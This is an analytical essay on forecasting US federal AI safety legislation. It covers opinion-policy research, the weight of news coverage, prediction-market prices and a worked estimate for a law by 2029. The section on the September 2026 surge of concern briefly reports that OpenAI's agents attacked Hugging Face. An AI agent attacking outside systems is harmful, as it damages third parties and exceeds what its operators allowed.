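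Voters don't clearly prefer one party on AI. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Either party could still win voters' trust on AI, but at the time neither had much reason to fear losing voters to the other over it.

Local opposition to data centers may be making AI more important to voters. Large majorities of 2026 voters opposed building data centers in their communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In the Ohio Senate race, voters who opposed them backed the winner, Democrat Sherrod Brown, according to CBS News exit polls (2026). But voters can oppose a nearby data center without wanting audits of AI models, and some of these voters would have supported Brown anyway.

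Observers disagree about how prominent AI was in the campaign as a whole. Sen. Bernie Sanders said that it had become a major issue all over the country (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). Klaassen, Klonick and Smith write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that it was rarely the headline issue. Both could be true, since an issue can come up in many races without deciding them.

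### How to test whether sentiment overpredicts enactment

A poll showing 80% support for a bill can't prove that people who see strong support or heavy attention expect more laws than actually pass. That is a claim about forecasts, and the poll measures support. Someone who reads the poll and gives the bill a 5% chance may not be making a mistake.

A proper test would start with a list of bills chosen before anyone knew their outcomes. For each bill, researchers would record public support, how important voters considered the issue, and the amount of news coverage. They would also ask advocates, lobbyists and ordinary news readers how likely the bill was to become law. After the Congress ended, they would compare the average probability with the share of bills enacted, and check whether any overestimate was larger for bills with more support and coverage. If people overestimated every bill's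 chances by the same amount, sentiment wouldn't be the cause.

The test would need a lot of bills. Suppose the average forecast for 100 bills is 10%, and 4 become law. If the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent, there would be only about a 2% chance of four or fewer passing, so this result would be good evidence that the forecasts were too high. With 20 bills and the same average forecast, there would be a 12% chance of none passing even if the forecasts were right. Bills in the same Congress also tend to fail together, so the test would have to cover several Congresses.

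Nobody appears to have assembled such data for AI bills. Political scientists have compared public opinion with policy, mostly on other subjects, but their studies show how much support helps a proposal, not how much people think it helps.

### What research on opinion and policy has found

The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favored a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They also estimated the views of middle-income people and roughly the richest tenth, and recorded which sides 43 powerful interest groups took.

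When a narrow majority of the public favored a change, it happened about 30% of the time. Even when 80% favored a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

These rates are much higher than the base rate for bills in Congress, for good reasons. Pollsters ask about prominent proposals, four years is twice the life of a bill, and a policy can be adopted through any of several bills. A forecaster can't use 43% as the chance that a popular AI bill becomes law. The difference between the two rates is more useful. In terms of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), going from 30% to 43% means multiplying by

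(0.43 / 0.57) / (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 1.8.

If the same factor applied to a bill with narrow majority support and a 3% chance of becoming law, raising its support to 80% would increase that chance to only about 5%.

Gilens and Page are better known for concluding that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. When their model included only middle-income opinion, moving that opinion from the bottom of its range to the top raised the predicted chance of a policy change by 64 percentage points. When they added the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the effect of middle-income opinion fell to 3 points, and the effect of affluent opinion was 76 points.

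Critics have disputed this conclusion in two ways. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the statistical model would greatly underestimate average citizens' influence even if it were large, because their views are so similar to those of the affluent.

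The critics are persuasive about the 3 points, but a forecaster doesn't need to settle the argument over who causes policy to change. Popular changes happen more often than unpopular ones, so a poll is useful to a forecaster who has nothing else to go on.

State governments also often depart from majority opinion. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in every state on 39 policies, including abortion, health care and education. Most national polls interview too few people in a small state to measure its opinion directly, so Lax and Phillips used those polls to estimate the views of each type of person, by characteristics such as age, race and education. They then weighted the estimates by how many people of each type live in each state.

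Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. A popular state bill doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of passing, because the study looked at existing policies instead of following bills, and a mismatch can be an old law that most people now dislike as well as a new one that legislators never passed. Policy also responded strongly to opinion, so more support made a policy more likely. The match was better on issues that got more public attention, which is a reason to take Navigator Research's rising priority figures seriously.

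For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues sampled 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on, interviewed more than 300 people involved, and followed each issue for about four years. Policy didn't change at all on around 60% of the issues. When it did change, the change was usually large.

Money was a surprisingly poor predictor of which side won in the issues Baumgartner and colleagues studied, partly, they argue, because rich and poor groups often end up on the same side. Defending the status quo helped most. Their sample is especially useful because it includes obscure issues that no pollster would ask about, but many of the proposals in it had nothing to do with regulating a new industry.

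The research supports a modest version of the claim. Large majorities often fail to get what they want, and anyone who expects a policy to win because it has 80% support will be wrong more often than not. It is less certain that people make this mistake, but they might for several reasons.

### Why people might expect too many laws

Polls suggest that support for AI rules is broad but weak, which is one reason it can mislead forecasters. A headline number counts someone who would change their vote over the issue the same as someone who had never thought about it before the pollster called. A small group that cares intensely can matter more to a legislator than a large group that will have forgotten the issue by election day. This became less of a problem during 2026, as more people came to see AI as a priority.

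Introducing a bill also earns a legislator credit whether or not it passes. David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that members win votes partly by taking positions, and a bill is a very clear way to take one. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company releases an advanced AI model, was one of two new proposals in the first week of December 2026, when the Congress had about a month left. Schiff can introduce it again in January and use the time to find supporters, so it would be unfair to call the bill a stunt. But we can infer very little from its introduction about whether Congress will enact it.

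Organized opponents can stop a bill with one veto player or gatekeeper on their side, while supporters need all of them. In autumn 2026 a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Sen. Mark Warner, although the Senate passed two of his other bills, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A forecaster who judged the safety bill by how many people wanted it would have missed the objection.

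News coverage may make this worse, because a bill's introduction gives reporters an event to cover, while most bills fail without one. In September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) listed five of the dozens of bills that members had introduced. Readers could easily conclude that those five were likely to become law. When the Congress ends on 3 January, thousands of bills will die at once, and few will get their own story. Some reporters do follow failures closely, and Everett and Gold gave the stalled Senate talks as much prominence as Semafor had given their momentum. Measuring how lopsided the coverage is would require counting the stories about each bill's introduction and the stories about its end.

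Advocates also know the plan for their own bill better than they know the record of similar bills. Psychologists call forecasting from such a plan the inside view. In a study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994), students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Advocates have far less control over Congress than students have over a thesis, so their plans should go wrong more often. But an advocate may know that a committee chair has privately agreed to a markup, which wouldn't appear in the record of similar bills.

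The last reason is arithmetic. Suppose a bill has to get through five steps, each with a 70% chance once it has passed the one before. Every step looks likely, but the chance of getting through all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

Even 80% at each step gives only 33%. To have an even chance overall, the bill needs about 87% at every step.

People seem to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people bet either on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each marble back. Most chose the seven draws, although that bet wins 48% of the time and the single draw wins 50%. Their estimate for seven draws apparently stayed too close to the 90% chance for one.

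Multiplying the chances at each stage can also produce a forecast that is too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who had cleared the first few hurdles was stronger than Silver had assumed, so the chances at the later ones should have been higher. A stage model for bills gives too low a probability for the same reason if its later steps use figures for ordinary bills.

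### How much weight to give attention

Bayes's rule shows how far evidence should move a forecast. Suppose 1,000 bills have a base rate of 3%, so 30 become law and 970 fail. Suppose also that 80% of the enacted bills get heavy news coverage beforehand, compared with 20% of the failed ones. These figures are invented, and they make coverage a fairly strong signal.

Of the 30 successful bills, 24 get heavy coverage. So do 194 of the 970 failures. The chance that a heavily covered bill becomes law is therefore

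24 / (24 + 194) ≈ 11%.

Coverage nearly quadruples the bill's 3% chance of becoming law, but the bill still fails about nine times out of ten. People who find this surprising are probably confusing the chance that a covered bill is enacted with the 80% chance that an enacted bill got coverage. Without coverage, the bill's chance falls from 3% to under 1%.

The signal weakens quickly if reporters also write about many bills that fail.

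| Failed bills with heavy coverage | Chance for a covered bill |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 60% | 4% |
| 80% | 3% |

The lower rows are probably more accurate for someone comparing AI safety bills in late 2026, when nearly every serious one was in the news. Coverage could then help distinguish AI safety bills from other bills, but not from each other.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a forecaster moves from 3% to 11% because of the coverage, then sees a poll showing growing concern. Treating the poll as independent evidence of the same strength would raise the forecast to 33%. But the coverage may have caused the concern, or the poll may have prompted some of the coverage. If both reflect the same event, the poll should hardly move the forecast. Letters from members, new caucuses and statements from advocates often overlap in the same way.

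Forecasters should count only attention that comes before the decisive votes. Reporters write about a law because the president signed it, and including those stories would make coverage look like a much better predictor than it is. Some earlier coverage also adds little to a forecast because it was prompted by something the forecaster already knows, such as leaders scheduling a vote.

### When attention comes before a law

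Attention does sometimes come before a law, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is the best example involving AI. Sens. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, after teenage girls in several states found that classmates were using AI to make fake nude pictures of them. The victims and their parents told their stories in public. The act bans such images and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

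The Senate passed the bill without objection in December 2024 and again in February 2025, after the new Congress began. Melania Trump campaigned for it in March. The House passed it in April by 409 to 2, and the president signed it on 19 May. A forecaster who had ignored the publicity and stayed at the base rate would have been badly wrong.

But the bill had other advantages that a forecaster could see at the time. Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025. The president's wife was the bill's most prominent supporter, so a veto was very unlikely. Several large technology companies endorsed it. Civil-liberties groups warned that platforms would remove lawful material to be safe, but no one with the power to block the bill took up their objection. The publicity may well have persuaded House leaders to hold a vote that spring instead of later, but it would be hard to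 show that it did more.

The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by a wide margin but died in the House. It was also about protecting children online, and grieving parents also campaigned for it. The two bills had similar public sympathy, but the Kids Online Safety Act, unlike the other bill, did not have the agreement of everyone who could stop it.

A shock can also make Congress act much faster than usual for a short time. Solender notes that crises are now the most common occasion for the two parties to work together, and cites three laws from 2021 and 2022 on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety. These examples are only partly persuasive, because they leave out the crises after which Congress did nothing.

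Congress has both blocked and passed gun measures after school shootings. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, about 90% of Americans supported background checks on more gun sales. In April 2013 a bipartisan proposal for them got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, on 24 May 2022, Congress passed a gun law in about a month, with votes from 15 Republican senators. The 2022 law was narrower than the 2013 proposal in important ways and didn't require background checks on all sales, although most of the public still wanted them.

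The period for action on guns in 2022 was short. In June, 55% of voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote, level with the economy, but by October the figure had fallen 17 points (Gallup, 2022). The new gun law may have satisfied some voters, but attention often fades even when nothing passes. A forecaster should therefore raise the odds of passage more for the weeks after a shock than for the following year, unless another shock seems likely. This exception matters for AI because companies keep releasing more capable models and further incidents are quite plausible.

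Baumgartner and colleagues argue that many proposals fail because officials are busy with other things, without anyone having to defeat them. Attention can remove that obstacle, but not the others a bill faces.

### The surge of September 2026

Public concern about AI rose quickly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face in July. LaCasse reports that on 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging them to "act now" on safety legislation. Leading companies rarely ask for mandatory rules, and OpenAI's request removed one of the usual objections to them.

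Many members of Congress responded. Hawley and Blumenthal pushed their bill for an Energy Department program to test advanced AI, including for the risk that people lose control of it. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models. LaCasse mentions a plan by Sanders to ban superintelligence, and Solender describes a new bipartisan caucus that wanted to start work on a federal framework. A forecaster counting bills, letters and press conferences would have seen more activity than ever before.

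The people who could stop a law were much less moved. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Speaker Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their group didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September.

Lawmakers can become more willing to regulate AI even when they have little chance of acting soon. Two articles published on 16 September reported these developments. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to act before the election as "essentially shut". McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate, but that the process might not be quick.

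Congress had enacted no binding AI safety law by 4 December. The Senate talks and Warner's bill had both stalled. Newsweek reported in December that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee and that members were talking about what the next Congress would do.

Congress passed no safety law by early December. That fits the idea that attention leads people to overestimate a bill's chances, but it's weak evidence for it. Suppose the surge in attention had raised the chance of a law by then from 1% to 10%. Congress would still have passed nothing 90% of the time, compared with 99% without the surge, so the lack of a law barely helps distinguish the two cases. It is strong evidence only against a forecast that a law was likely that autumn.

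The surge did change what members were willing to propose. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills on 4 December: Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft called the SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and a Republican, and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan has therefore dropped preemption from her bill. She may lose Republican votes as a result, because a single national standard was a main reason for Republicans to support it.

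The Trump administration also acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. Trump's position on AI safety may therefore have changed since September, and if so, that matters more for the 2027 bills than any poll. But he may also prefer rules he can change himself, and see less need to sign a law.

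Newsom's order of 18 September was an executive action too. Presidents and governors can respond to public alarm within weeks because they don't need majorities in two chambers. A surge of concern will often produce some government action, but that action is more likely to be an order than a statute.

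## How forecasters have done, and a worked estimate

Forecasters have been estimating the chance of federal AI legislation since at least 2023. Crowds gave a law in 2025 almost no chance and were right, but an early public bet and many of the market prices for a law in 2026 implied far higher probabilities. To judge any of these forecasts, we need the exact question and the date, because the price of one contract fell from 30% to 9% in about three weeks.

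### Hammond's bet

In August 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond argued that Congress was more likely to pass major AI legislation before 2025 than most people thought. His post for the Foundation for American Innovation, *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), compares AI with the pandemic. Congress passed the $2.2 trillion CARES Act two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and Hammond expected a similar shock over AI within 12 to 18 months. He argued that base rates would then be a poor guide because Congress does little for long periods and then a lot at once. He also thought Democrats would hurry because they were likely to lose the Senate.

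Hammond then made a public bet. Ezra Brodey would pay him $400 if the president signed a qualifying law by 10 January 2025, and otherwise Hammond would pay Brodey $800. With a probability *p* of a law, the bet breaks even when

p × 400 = (1 − p) × 800, so p = 2/3.

A bettor trying to make money would need to put the chance above 67%. That is hard to reconcile with Hammond's own remark that the probability "may not be high in absolute terms".

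The terms were generous to Hammond. Manifold's *Will the U.S. Congress pass, by January 10, 2025, a major bill* lists more than a dozen provisions, any one of which would have been enough, including a duty to disclose how much computing power a developer used for training. But by the deadline Congress had passed nothing that most people would call major AI regulation, so he should have lost. He might have had an argument based on the defense bills, because the list included "guidelines or standards" for testing AI where human safety is at risk.

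Hammond could have reached two-thirds by giving the jolt an 80% chance of arriving in time and Congress an 83% chance of acting on it, but both would have been very high. Public alarm on anything like that scale didn't come until September 2026, well after his deadline, and nearly three months later Congress still hadn't passed a safety law. The CARES Act also gave out money, whereas an AI safety law imposes costs on companies. Hammond was right that Democrats would want to hurry, but they needed Republican votes, and after the 2024 election Republicans preferred to wait. That November, Axios described hopes for AI regulation as "all but dead".

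### Forecasts for 2025

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus combine probability estimates from many people. On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 9 cents implies a chance of roughly 9%. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money called mana.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a law substantively regulating AI systems or their development would be enacted before 1 January 2026. The crowd's final estimate was 1%. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports a three-point drop since 1 May 2025, so the estimate was about 4% on that date.

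Kalshi's question for the same year was narrower in some ways and wider in others. The contract's rules, *AILEGISLATION*, require a law that restricts products using large language models, for example by banning their creation or limiting their training or export. Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks financial and political data, reported a price of 6% about a month before the deadline. Kalshi's traders may have allowed for a law on exports, which RAND's crowd didn't have to consider, but 6% still looks high.

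Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), a question about the moratorium on state AI laws, opened on 6 June 2025. A later copy shows the crowd forecast at 3%, unchanged over the previous month. That suggests the copy was made after 1 July, when the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill. If so, the 3% mostly reflects what had already happened and deserves little credit as a forecast.

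### Forecasts for 2026

Prices for 2026 started much higher. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows Kalshi's contract for the year at 32% in March, the month the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override state AI laws while keeping some safeguards.

Reporters were more sceptical. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) gave a federal standard "long odds" in April. A March article, reprinted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as *Tech* (2026), argued that Republicans had a reason to offer concessions while they still held the House, but that Democrats who expected to win it had a reason to wait. Lieu said they should wait. The Senate talks did stall before the election, although disagreement over the text may explain that just as well.

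Polymarket ran a market on whether the United States would enact an "AI safety bill" before 2027. Reports of its price differ mainly because they come from different days. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows 30% on 11 May 2026, and another Orrery page from that month shows a drop to 23% in one day. By 3 June the price was 9%, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*.

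The price fell as activity in Washington picked up. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI called for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on AI. The order may have made a statute seem less necessary, but so few people were trading that one determined seller could also have caused much of the drop.

Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38% in November 2025 and 24% in March 2026. Its definition of preemption is broad enough to include a law that overrides only a few kinds of state AI rules or penalizes states for having them.

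Metaculus' question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had 820 forecasters and stood at 21% in July 2026. That figure includes the chance that Trump would act alone by executive order, so the forecasters' estimate for a statute must have been lower.

| Forecaster | Event | When | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Major AI regulation by 10 January 2025 | August 2023 | 67% or more | No |
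| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Law regulating AI systems before 2026 | 1 May 2025 | 4% | No |
| Good Judgment Open | Senate passes moratorium by reconciliation before 2026 | Probably after 1 July 2025 | 3% | No |
| Kalshi | Law restricting language models by the end of 2025 | Late 2025 | 6% | No |
| Manifold | Preemption by 3 January 2027 | November 2025 | 38% | None by 5 December 2026 |
| Kalshi | Law restricting language models by 1 January 2027 | March 2026 | 32% | None by 5 December 2026 |
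| Polymarket | "AI safety bill" before 2027 | 11 May 2026 | 30% | None by 5 December 2026 |
| Polymarket | The same | 3 June 2026 | 9% | None by 5 December 2026 |
| Metaculus | AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 | July 2026 | 21% | No statute by 5 December 2026 |

### Had forecasters already discounted public enthusiasm?

In 2025, forecasters seem to have distinguished public support for an AI safety law from its chance of passing. Gallup found 80% support for AI safety rules that spring, while RAND's crowd forecasters gave a law a 4% chance. Senior congressional staffers made a similar distinction in a Punchbowl News survey from no later than May 2024. In that survey, 63% said their member thought it important for the Congress then in session to prioritize legislation on AI risks, but only 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year.

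In April 2026, 11% of staffers told Punchbowl News that a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress (18% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats). That figure is the share who thought passage likely, not the probability they gave it. If the 11% put the chance at 70% and everyone else put it at 10%, the average estimate would be about 17%.

Staffers can still be too hopeful. In the same survey, 37% called a law on crypto market structure likely, but by 10 October Polymarket traders put the leading bill's chance at 5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026).

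There is more reason to suspect overprediction in small play-money markets with distant deadlines. Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* resolved as no. Its page lists related markets at 82% for testing requirements on frontier models by 2028 and 49% for a licence requirement. Those traders could still be right, but nothing in Congress's record supports 82%, and a market on a popular idea probably attracts people who like it.

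The prices of roughly 30% in spring 2026 are harder to judge. An event with a 30% chance fails to happen 70% of the time, so one year without a law is weak evidence that 30% was too high.

### Why the prices are hard to trust

Very little money was behind some of these numbers. When Polymarket's price was 30%, about $1,900 was available to trade against and nobody had traded for a day. When the price later fell seven points, the reported volume was $151.51. On Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, an automated account switched sides after a language model put the chance at 45%, up from the account's earlier 12%. The evidence it cited included a Senate bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks, which the question's criteria appear to exclude.

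An even smaller market, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, put the chance of a law before 2029 at 69% and before 2030 at 66%. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030. The market had four traders, and its prices had been the same eight months earlier.

Betting against an unlikely event also ties up money. Someone who thinks a bill has a 1% chance can buy "No" at 97 cents when "Yes" costs 3. The expected return is

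0.99 / 0.97 − 1 ≈ 2.1%.

If the contract has seven months to run, a savings account paying 4% a year would earn about 2.3% over that time with no risk. A price of 3% can therefore persist even if every serious trader thinks the probability is 1%. Near the end of Polymarket's 2025 market, Struct recorded someone paying $918 for "No" shares that would pay $919, and few people will bother to correct a price for a $1 gain.

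This can't explain all the high prices. A trader who agreed with RAND's 1% estimate could have bought Kalshi's "No" at 94 cents and expected to earn about 5% in a month. But Kalshi limited each member to a $25,000 position, so the trader could expect to make at most about $1,300 before fees, which is not much for a professional.

The titles of these contracts can also mislead. To count as Polymarket's "AI safety bill", a bill had to ban certain AI systems, limit how developers train them or how people use them, or require human oversight. A law barring chatbots from some kinds of customer service would count, even though it might have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, while a law requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and undergo audits might not. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* explains that the TAKE IT DOWN Act didn't settle Kalshi's contract because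 the act bans publishing fake intimate images, but that a ban on creating them with language models would have settled it.

The wording can change during trading. In June 2025 the creator of Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* repeatedly revised what would count, deciding that a penalty of up to $500 million per state wouldn't be a moratorium but one of $40 billion might be. On 1 July the creator undid the market's resolution to work out the details. Good Judgment Open's rules had counted a moratorium tied to federal funding from the start, so Cruz's broadband version could have produced a yes there and a no on Manifold.

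The biggest limit on judging forecasters' accuracy is the small number of resolved questions. The 2025 questions from RAND, Kalshi and Polymarket all tested much the same thing, so together they amount to about one observation. They also all resolved as no, so a forecaster who always said 0% would have the best Brier score. If forecasters gave 12% to events that really had a 4% chance, it would take 24 independent failures in a row before the probability of such a run, assuming 12% was right, fell below 5%. State questions would help, since some of them resolve as yes. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) set a deadline of 7 February 2026, which was late enough to include Governor Hochul's signature in December.

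### An estimate for a federal law by January 2029

What is the chance that a federal law placing binding safety duties on frontier developers is enacted before 3 January 2029? A law counts if it requires the developers of the most capable models to take steps against serious harm and penalizes them if they don't. A duty to publish a risk plan and follow it is enough, even if the law also preempts state rules. Chip controls, voluntary standards and executive orders don't count.

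The deadline is the last day of the next Congress. The current Congress could still act in its final weeks, but the chance is well under 1%, so the estimate leaves it out.

Congress could pass the text as a separate bill, with probability *A*. If it doesn't, it could still enact the text as part of a must-pass bill, with probability *B*. The chance that the text becomes law is then *A* + (1 − *A*) × *B*, as with the AI export bill.

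Every input below is a judgement. The figures are much higher than they would be for one named bill because any qualifying bill counts.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bill passes one chamber | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Both chambers then pass the same text | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Trump then signs it or Congress overrides him | 25% | 55% | 75% |
| **Separate law (A)** | **2%** | **12%** | **29%** |
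| One chamber passes a must-pass bill containing the duties | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| The duties stay in the text both chambers pass | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Trump then signs it or Congress overrides him | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| **Law through a must-pass bill (B)** | **1%** | **5%** | **17%** |
| **Either** | **3%** | **16%** | **41%** |

The central estimate of the chance that a separate bill passes one chamber is 70%, because Democrats will control the House floor and have several bills to choose from. The high estimate is 85%, because they could campaign even on a bill that Trump vetoed. The low estimate is 50%, because committees could spend two years arguing over the text.

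Agreement between the chambers is harder because Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. The central estimate is 30%, assuming that a few Republicans want a law but most will ask for preemption, which the leading bills no longer contain. The September talks failed even with the majority leader taking part, and if new talks fail too, 15% is more realistic. Another serious incident, or continued pressure from OpenAI for federal rules, could raise the estimate to 45%.

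The chance of a signature depends on how the bill got that far. Suppose there's a 25% chance that Trump becomes willing to accept safety duties. If he does, Republicans will find it easier to vote for a bill, so say the chambers agree 60% of the time and he signs 95% of those bills. If he doesn't, say they agree 20% of the time and the bill becomes law in 15% of those cases, mostly by override. The chance of agreement is then

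0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 30%,

and the chance of agreement followed by enactment is

0.25 × 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 16.5%.

Dividing 16.5 by 30 gives 55%. Averaging 95% and 15% with the original weights would give only 35%, because it leaves out the fact that a bill is more likely to reach Trump if he wants it.

The high figure of 75% reflects the president's March request for a federal framework and the administration's demand that developers hire outside auditors. The low figure of 25% allows for his continued opposition, or for an unrelated dispute that keeps him from signing. For example, according to UBS, he signalled in the summer of 2026 that he wouldn't sign a housing bill that both chambers had passed overwhelmingly unless Republicans also passed a voter registration bill.

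The central estimate of 30% for a must-pass bill passing one chamber reflects two annual defense bills that Democrats will have a large part in writing. Proposals circulating for the defense bill in November 2025 already included language modelled on California's frontier law, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. But the leaders of both Armed Services committees were wary of adding AI provisions, even though House leaders were considering it (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). If the new leaders are just as wary, 15% is a better estimate. A major incident shortly before the committees write their bills could raise it to 50%.

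The central estimate for the duties staying in the bill is 20%, which matches the record of contested AI provisions, one success in five attempts. The chance could be as low as 10% because a separate bill would already have failed, which suggests strong opposition, or as high as 35% because Democrats will chair the committees that negotiate the text. If the duties stay in, the chance of enactment is about 90% because Trump wants defense spending. It could be as low as 80% because he vetoed a defense bill in 2020, or as high as 97%, partly because Congress overrode that veto.

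### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Estimate with the low value | Estimate with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bill passes one chamber | 13% | 19% |
| Both chambers pass the same text | 11% | 22% |
| Signature or override of a separate bill | 10% | 20% |
| One chamber passes a must-pass bill with the duties | 14% | 20% |
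| The duties stay in the final text | 14% | 20% |
| Signature or override of a must-pass bill | 16% | 17% |

The estimate is most sensitive to whether the chambers agree, and almost as sensitive to whether Trump would sign a separate bill. Both depend on Trump's position, so it's more informative to vary that directly. The estimate would be about 7% if a forecaster knew he would never accept safety duties, and about 43% if the forecaster knew he would. These figures fit what a supporter of a deal told Semafor in June, that a framework could pass if Trump endorsed it and used some of his influence to support it.

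The range from 3% to 41% is wider than a reasonable forecaster's uncertainty, because reaching either end requires all six inputs to be wrong in the same direction. A range of perhaps 7–30% is more sensible.

### Comparison with the base rate and the markets

If the current Congress ends without a safety law, none of the five Congresses since 2017 will have passed one. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids a forecast of zero by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

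(0 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 14%.

The rule starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which is too favorable an assumption for Congress, so the base rate is probably lower than 14%. The central estimate of 16% is therefore a moderate increase on the record. Some increase is justified because there is a new majority, companies have asked for regulation and the public now gives AI a higher priority, but Trump's veto limits how large the increase should be.

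The closest comparison from a forecasting platform is a Metaculus question on whether a law, regulation or executive order will require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) shows the forecast at 35% in August 2025, and it was 25% that November. A president can issue an order without Congress, so 16% for a statute is compatible with 25% for any of the three. These forecasts are also more than a year old and don't reflect the 2026 election.

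Polymarket's 9% in June covered about seven months. If the monthly chance stayed constant, that would become roughly 28% over two years. But Congress doesn't pass laws at a constant rate, and Polymarket's rules would count some laws that impose no safety duties on developers, so the 28% is a weak reason to raise the 16%.

### Events that should change the estimate

Each figure in the table changes the relevant input and leaves the others alone.

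| Date | Event | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The White House enforces its deadline for outside auditors and asks Congress to write it into law | 25% or more |
| From January 2027 | Trump says he will sign a bill with binding safety duties | About 43% |
| From January 2027 | Trump convincingly rules out any such law | About 7% |
| First half of 2027 | One chamber passes a separate safety bill | 21% |
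| Summer or autumn of 2027 | One chamber passes a defense bill containing the duties | 27% |
| December 2027 | The final defense bill leaves them out | About 14% |
| Any time before January 2029 | Both chambers pass the same separate bill | 57% |

If the House passes an AI safety bill by a huge margin in spring 2027, the forecast should rise by only about five points, because the estimate already includes a 70% chance that a bill gets that far. The forecast should rise further if dozens of House Republicans vote for the bill, because that would also raise the chances of agreement and of a veto override.

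The November 2028 election could change the odds within a day, as the 2024 election did, especially for a bill whose text the two parties haven't agreed on by then. Any bill that reaches Trump after about 22 December 2028 could also die unsigned when the Congress ends.
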